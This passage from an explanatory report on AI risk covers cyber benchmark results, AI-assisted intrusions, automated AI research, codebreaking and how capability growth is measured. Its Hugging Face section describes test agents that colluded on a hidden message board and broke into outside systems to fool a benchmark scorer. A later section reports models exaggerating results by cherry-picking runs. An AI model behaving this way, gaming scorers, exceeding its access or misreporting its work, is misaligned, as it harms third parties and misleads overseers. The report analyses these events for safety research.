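| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
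| Short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

With 226 challenges, chance is a much less plausible explanation than it was for AISI's ten attempts. Treating the challenges as independent gives 95% intervals of about 11% to 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% to 45% for GPT-6 Astra. The difficulty labels are less reliable because they are predictions, and both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones.

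Epoch AI collected CyScenarioBench scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different developers were comparable, so GPT-6 Astra's 59% is probably a real advance on both models as well as on OpenAI's previous model.

GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting these flaws to the people responsible for the products and has withheld the technical details. The model used another flaw, in a common web browser, to run its own code, but the test had one of the browser's main protections switched off. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser on an ordinary computer.

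The model improved at almost everything else, but its evasion score barely changed. Attackers need to avoid detection when someone is defending the network, and AISI's ranges did not test that skill. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Attacks that people have carried out with AI

Real intrusions provide evidence that simulations cannot, because the victims' defences are real. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

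Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. The model also sometimes produced false results, such as login details that did not work or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its output. The account comes mainly from Anthropic, which could see how the group used its model but had less information about what happened inside the victims' networks.

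Criminals have used similar methods. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. This case, together with the state-linked operations and AI-generated ransomware that Meserole described to Congress, leaves little doubt that attackers find AI useful.

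Both campaigns took place more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the attackers used much weaker models. A model that cannot complete a 32-step range alone can still be useful in a real intrusion if a person directs it and corrects its mistakes. Skilled people may therefore be able to misuse a model before tests of autonomous attacks show the danger.

The cases are weaker evidence of how much difference AI made. Unlike uplift trials, they have no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same organisations the attackers would have reached without AI. Published cases are also an incomplete sample, because misuse of open-weight models is hard to detect and many victims prefer not to disclose attacks.

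### What a national catastrophe would require

None of these intrusions came close to the catastrophes the definitions describe. If all 17 victims of the extortion campaign had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's $1 billion threshold. Ransoms are only part of the cost of an attack, but the gap is very large.

Cyberattacks can cause damage on that scale even without AI. NotPetya, malware that the US government blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. That is ten times California's figure and a tenth of the $100 billion that the Delphi study used. NotPetya was destructive because it spread by itself from one network to another and made computers unusable. The 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, involved separate intrusions aimed at stealing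 information.

A model that finds and exploits flaws in widely used software is more dangerous to a country than one that is only good at attacking companies one by one. An attacker who tries to break into 20 electricity companies, with a 30% chance of success at each, should expect to get into six. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into all 20 is 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. But the attempts would not be independent if all 20 companies relied on the same flawed product, because one exploit might then work against every one of them.

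Even after breaking in, an attacker would usually have to keep essential services out of action for some time to cause many deaths, and engineers can sometimes operate equipment by hand or restore it from backups. The three completions of Cooling Tower show that a model can carry out a simulated industrial attack, but the simulation had no staff trying to stop the attack or repair the damage.

Attackers' motives also limit the harm. Spies want to stay hidden, and extortionists need victims who can pay, so neither has much reason to shut down a country's essential services. A government at war or a group that only wants to cause chaos might. Skilled attackers with such motives have been rare in peacetime, which is reassuring as long as large attacks still take skill.

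How quickly organisations fix vulnerabilities may matter as much as how skilled attackers are. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A published fix protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers find the vulnerability. An AI-assisted attack that spread through one shared product faster than its users could update it would be far stronger evidence of national danger than another rise in extortion victims.

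## Judging autonomy, automated AI research and codebreaking

Tests of AI's biology and hacking skills use predefined tasks, such as troubleshooting an experiment or breaking into a simulated network. It is harder to test in advance whether AI agents will do harm that nobody asked for, whether AI can speed up AI research, or whether it can break the encryption that governments and companies rely on. Agents that behave well in small trials may still behave badly in large ones, and testers can't write an answer key for a discovery that nobody has made yet. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from events in the second half of 2026.

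### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Over the following week, they gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into systems used by customers of two other services. Nobody had told the agents to attack any of these targets.

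The agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. Most ran on an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate for six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 already established on it when the attack began took part.

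#### What the agents were trying to do

The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the test. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They had also read about the benchmark online and believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so breaking into Hugging Face's systems did not raise the agents' scores.

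OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, calling attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver". If the agents only wanted answers, keeping the answers out of reach might be enough to prevent the behaviour, but agents that are trying to fool a scorer could cause similar trouble in any test whose scoring they misunderstand. The evidence favours METR's account, since many agents already had the right answer and OpenAI acknowledges that they kept going because of what they expected the scorer to check. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, also lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, though some did look for solutions or for access that other agents could use.

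That reasoning also shows that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Some refused to take part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

#### What the incident shows about unordered harm

An AI system can attack a real company even when neither its goal nor its user is hostile. One did so in pursuit of a test score. Safeguards against malicious requests would not have blocked the attack, because there was no malicious request.

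The incident also shows why small trials can miss this kind of danger. If one agent in 1,000 would set up an unauthorised message board, a trial of 100 independent agents would have only a 9.5% chance of including such an agent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With 10,000 agents the chance is over 99.99%, and once the board exists, other agents can join it without having thought of it themselves. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, do not cover this effect of running many agents. METR found that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

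People regained control of the agents, but slowly. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, and Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. The incident was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people had a clear way to stop the agents once they understood what was happening. The reported damage is also far below California's threshold for catastrophe. However, the agents were focused on a scorer, and agents with the same access but a different goal could have done much more harm.

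OpenAI's safeguards for public products would probably have helped. The company later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also believes that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Monitoring may give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI improved it with the benefit of hindsight. Both findings suggest that the danger is greatest inside AI companies, where staff run the newest models with the fewest restrictions.

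METR's investigation had limits. The three investigators read more than a thousand very long transcripts with heavy reliance on AI that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions are the most important for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, and they cannot be answered from a single incident.

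### Why faster AI research would affect every other danger

Some reassuring judgements about AI depend on what models cannot yet do. METR, for example, agreed in October 2026 that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Such judgements would go out of date sooner if AI sped up the research that produces new models.

A better general-purpose model tends to be better at biology, hacking and long independent tasks. If AI cut the time between generations of models from a year to six months, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, but vaccine trials and new laws would take as long as they do now. Each improved model could also help to build the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating research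 first, so they have a strong incentive to remove people from the process, which would make the results harder to understand or control.

Speeding up part of a research project speeds up the whole by less. If AI makes half of the project ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. The overall speed-up therefore depends on which parts of research AI can do, and whether the rest still needs people or scarce computing power.

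### AI that chooses experiments

AI is already good at writing research code. Choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them is a separate skill, which researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. The second model also wrote and ran code for human experts, who could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

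The score compares how much computing an expert and a model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's score is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so on average it needed a little over 17 hours of computing to match what the human baseline achieved in 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

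The human baseline was the best expert attempt on each problem. Twenty-four experts took part, but only about three attempted each problem on average, with a minimum of two. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can compete with a good researcher, though beating the best of three is much less impressive than beating the best of 24. The interval reflects variation among problems and among the model's runs, but it does not seem to reflect how much the baseline would change with different experts.

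Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly that it reached a good result with less computing. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has improved at a steady, much slower rate. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined existing methods, and none included a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the lack of new components reflects the problems and the time allowed more than a difference between people and AI.

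The problems were also tidier than much real research. None needed more than one chip, and each came with a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers at the frontier often first have to decide what counts as progress. When the researchers withheld the score on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is in the direction one would expect, but with so few problems it could be due to chance, and the experts had not worked without the score.

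Small differences in skill can greatly change forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI might far exceed human ability, the median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and applies to the far larger experiments inside AI companies.

### AI that invents methods

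*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that was closer to a complete research project. Epoch AI chose a recent human-written paper that the two models being tested had never seen. The paper introduced a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a method that improved on an existing one by as much as the paper's did.

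GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A generous assessment would put it at 35%, but that doesn't adjust for Sol's method slowing training considerably. Even the small gain Sol made seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its technique as a failure.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and reported good ones, but even if a method has no effect, the best of ten runs will come out about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. Fable 5 described the repeats in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a related weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to find out how much its results varied by chance, whereas the strongest human experts measured this at the start. If people have to check everything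 an AI researcher reports, they lose some of the time it saved.

Two newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but it still did not match the original. This suggests that carrying out an idea remains difficult for AI even when the idea is in its training data.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from human research that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both of the resulting papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks with easily checked answers have encouraged people to think full automation is closer than it is.

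### Weighing the two results

The results of TasteVal and Epoch AI's test are compatible, because a model can be efficient at improving a score on a well-defined problem and still be poor at inventing a new method. Epoch AI's main result also concerns different models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are older than Opus 5.5, and models are improving so quickly that a few months matter.

The human comparisons also differ. TasteVal compared models with researchers hired to work on a given problem. Epoch AI compared them with a published success, and most research ideas never lead to one. A good human researcher given 3,000 hours of chip time and told to invent something might also achieve little. The 15% and 2% figures are therefore strong evidence that these models could not reliably reproduce a successful discovery, but weak evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher. Epoch AI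 has tested only one discovery so far and plans to test others.

AI that cannot do research alone can still make researchers faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people tried to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Changing only the model therefore made people 1.8 times as fast, though on a task with an obvious measure of success.

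The effect on published discoveries is less clear. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results. It found no dramatic acceleration for optimisations (ways to do a computation faster or with fewer resources), which are probably the closest of the three to everyday AI research. Companies may have made discoveries that they have not disclosed.

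### Google DeepMind's two statements

Outsiders depend on AI companies for evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research overall, and Google DeepMind has given two quite different impressions. In October 2026, the company said its own progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

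On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. On that broad definition, a company improves its AI recursively whenever its engineers use a model to fix bugs in the next one, whether or not progress accelerates. AI may also be doing a growing share of the work needed to keep progress steady as problems get harder. Or something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October statement is better evidence because it includes figures and refers to a measure of progress over time. An executive giving an interview about successful products has more reason to emphasise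 how advanced the lab is, though a company writing a safety report also has some reason to sound reassuring.

AI is doing a growing share of AI research, and the best models can now outperform experts at some of it. The public evidence does not show that AI can run the whole process or that it has made overall progress much faster. A sustained rise in a company's rate of progress, without a matching rise in computing power or staff, would be much stronger evidence of a speedup than another high benchmark score.

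### Why encryption matters

Encryption is mainly used to keep information secret and to prove where a message came from. Diplomats and spies depend most visibly on secrecy. A foreign government can record encrypted messages today and read them years later if it finds a way to break the code. If a government takes ten years to replace a type of encryption, and some of its secrets must last for 25, the old encryption has to hold for 35 years, because one of those secrets may be encrypted on the last day before the replacement.

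Infrastructure depends heavily on digital signatures, a form of cryptography. Computers use them to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer, a payment instruction from the bank and a command to a power station from its operator. An attacker who could forge signatures might send harmful instructions that look genuine. Many thousands of organisations share the same few encryption standards, so a practical break in one standard could affect them all at once.

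### The factoring record

RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but starting with 3,233 and finding 61 and 53 is harder. When the number is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors becomes impractical. An RSA user publishes the large number and keeps its two factors secret. Anyone who finds the factors can read the user's messages or forge their signature.

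*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the public record for factoring an official RSA challenge number, 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. This was an engineering achievement and did not involve a new factoring method.

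The difficulty of factoring rises much faster than the length of the key. A standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number *N* with the best published method is exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). It allows only rough comparisons, but these are enough to show how far the factoring record is from the keys in common use.

| Key length | Decimal digits | Status | Estimated work, relative to 896 bits |
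|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 250 | Record from 2020 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 260 | Record on 3 September 2026 | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | 270 | Record on 19 September 2026 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 309 | Obsolete, but still in some older systems | About 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 617 | Common today | About 35 billion |

Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips. That is plausible, given the estimate that factoring one takes 30 times the work of factoring the 896-bit number. Anyone still using such keys should replace them. Computers that could factor the 896-bit number in a day would need nearly 100 million years to factor a 2,048-bit key. Better engineering cannot speed that up enough, so an attack would require a new mathematical method or a large quantum computer.

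### The refuted hypothesis

AI has produced a new mathematical method in a neighbouring field. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many computer scientists had based other results. The New York Times covered it in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables, and the task is to decide whether any combination of answers satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis stated that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst cases. On this view, a better method could reduce the exponent, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to *n*.

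The AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the central idea on 16 October without human input.

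This does not break the encryption in use today, because RSA never depended on the hypothesis. Mathematicians have known for decades that factoring takes less than exponential time, which is why RSA keys are so long. The formula behind the table already reflects how fast factoring can be done.

The result also describes how the work grows as puzzles become very large, whereas an encryption key has a fixed size. To find a 128-bit key by solving a 3-SAT puzzle, an attacker would need to represent every step of the cipher's calculation, which would take many thousands of variables. A method that solves puzzles with *n* variables in 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, because its exponent grows more slowly than *n*. But with 10,000 variables it would need about 2^753 steps, while trying every key takes at most 2^128. The refutation alone therefore gives an attacker nothing to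 use, but a much faster method could change this comparison, so cryptographers still need to study the details.

The AI also did not settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer were yes, and there were a practical method for solving such problems, most modern encryption would fail.

The refutation reduces confidence in expert opinion about which problems are hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers is secure. People trust these systems largely because many capable mathematicians have tried to break them and failed. That record is less reassuring now that AI has overturned a belief that had survived the same kind of scrutiny.

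### Other results from the autumn

At least one result gave people more reason to trust encryption. Some US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common alternative to RSA, use "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that an internal model had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result, so a deliberate weakness now looks much less likely.

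People also used AI to solve dozens of historical ciphers, including one used in an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). These successes are little evidence that AI could break modern encryption, which its designers built to withstand computers.

Public codebreaking results can be easy to check. Anyone can confirm a factoring record by multiplying the two factors, and a computer can check a formal proof. But governments may be using AI on codes in secret, so AI may be better at codebreaking than public results show.

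### The NSA's reported request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

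The two companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). In it, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The case for a pause is that some discoveries cannot be taken back. Replacing an encryption standard across banks, satellites and industrial equipment takes years, and a new standard cannot protect messages already recorded. But the NSA's two roles complicate its request. It protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may have reasons, not shared by other users of the same encryption, to keep a weakness secret.

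Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If an American company stops looking for a weakness, a foreign agency may still find it, and the people who depend on the encryption will have lost time they could have used to replace it.

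Her argument is strong against a general pause on research, especially since two companies refuted the same hypothesis within weeks of each other. It is weaker against delaying publication of the details of a particular attack, which she does not oppose. Restricting the details while the owners of affected systems replace their encryption would preserve most of the benefit of the research. But it would work only if those owners learned enough to act, and a small team coordinating with an intelligence agency may not be the best group to tell them.

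Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have not said publicly which systems are affected or how much computing an attack would need. The public therefore has only the companies' word that it faces no immediate threat. Independent cryptographers could check that claim under a confidentiality agreement, much as METR's investigators did with the Hugging Face transcripts.

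## Measuring speed and recognising a jump

The faster AI models improve, the less time a government has to prepare for a dangerous capability. Researchers often express this speed as a doubling time, the time a measured capability takes to double. Most recent estimates for software and cyber tasks lie between three and eight months. Over two years, a capability grows eightfold at a doubling time of eight months and about 250-fold at three. Some of the spread in the estimates reflects real changes in the models, and some comes from which tasks the testers chose and when they started counting.

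### Building a time horizon

Percentage scores are a poor measure of speed because they cannot go above 100. In March 2025, METR introduced an alternative that rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It averages the times of their successful attempts using the geometric mean, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.

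The last step is to fit a curve relating the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *T*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's version as:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *T*

α reflects the model's ability, and β is how sharply its success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is shorter. If β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same model could then have a horizon of five hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. If β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels.

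A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new contractor and probably less for someone who already knows the code.

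### Fitting a doubling time

If a horizon grows exponentially, its length at time *t* is:

H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and *d* is the doubling time. Over 12 months, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold if *d* is 8 months, 5.9-fold if it is 4.7 months and 10-fold if it is 3.6 months.

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + *t*/*d*. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, fit a line and calculate *d* from the slope. They need many models because a result based on only two depends heavily on which two they choose. METR estimates horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, 121 minutes for o3, released in April, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. From Sonnet to Opus, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once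 every 3.7 months. Measured from o3 instead, it doubled 1.4 times in just over seven months, or once every 5.2 months.

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, which it described as an upper bound, meaning that progress might be faster. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The newer estimate covers the period from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The later start probably explains some of the change. The newer estimate does not depend on any one model, since AISI found that it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

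Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these capabilities have grown faster in recent years. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for largely software tasks. The table compares these figures with those in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

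| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
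| METR, January 2026 | Largely software | Since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Largely software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Largely software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Largely software | Up to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Progress has been faster since 2024 than it was before, but the figures do not show that it sped up again during 2026. The November figure looks like a sudden acceleration only when compared with METR's original estimate of about seven months, because METR had already measured 2.9 months for the period since 2024.

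The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks used. In January, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the models' estimated horizons shifted. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to annual growth of about 5-fold to 11-fold.

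Equal multiples on the chart may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and AI difficulty will stay the same for longer tasks.

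### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a human, and most benchmarks lack this data. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale without it. Like METR's method, the ECI draws on item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Hard tests can therefore still separate the best models after easier ones have become saturated. The disadvantage is that an ECI score of 174 means something only in comparison with other scores, whereas a five-hour time horizon gives a reader some idea of what a model can do.

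Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate.

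Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had given GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The three-point difference may come from re-estimating the scale as new results arrive, so it is safest to compare scores published at the same time. In Lee's separate scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An overall index can therefore hide a jump in one field, including a dangerous one.

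A separate cyber version of the index helps with this. It is built from the benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI adjusted the scores on ExploitGym and other benchmarks to account for impossible tasks. For CyberGym, for instance, it assumed that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to work from.

### Telling a jump from noise

A capability jump is a gain clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. One way to measure it is to fit a line to earlier models' scores over time and calculate when that line would have reached the new model's score. If the line rises by 12 points a year and a model scores 7 points above it, the model is seven months ahead.

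By this method, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both intervals exclude zero, so random variation in the scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The size of the jump is much less certain. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, Mythos Preview's interval would correspond to a horizon about 1.6 to 6.8 times as long as expected. This conversion is rough because it combines two different measures.

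People tend to notice models that beat the trend and forget those that don't, which makes them more likely to see a jump that didn't happen. If progress is steady and each of 20 models has a 5% chance of appearing well ahead of the trend, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will. Agreement between independent tests is therefore more persuasive than one surprising score. Mythos Preview also beat the trend in AISI's cyber time horizons. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Epoch AI's index includes several AISI tests, but much of the model's lead on the index came from benchmarks that AISI did not create.

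### A single break or a faster trend

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. This matters for planning because after an isolated break, capabilities would arrive some months early but then grow at the old rate, whereas under a faster trend, forecasts based on the old rate would fall further behind each month.

A one-time jump and a lasting increase in speed look the same when the first surprising model appears, and they can be hard to tell apart even a year later. Suppose a model is seven months ahead of a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the old rate returns, later models will stay about seven months ahead. If the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, the lead will grow to about 10.7 months over the next year. Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview was ten months wide, so it would take several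 later models to distinguish between these two leads.

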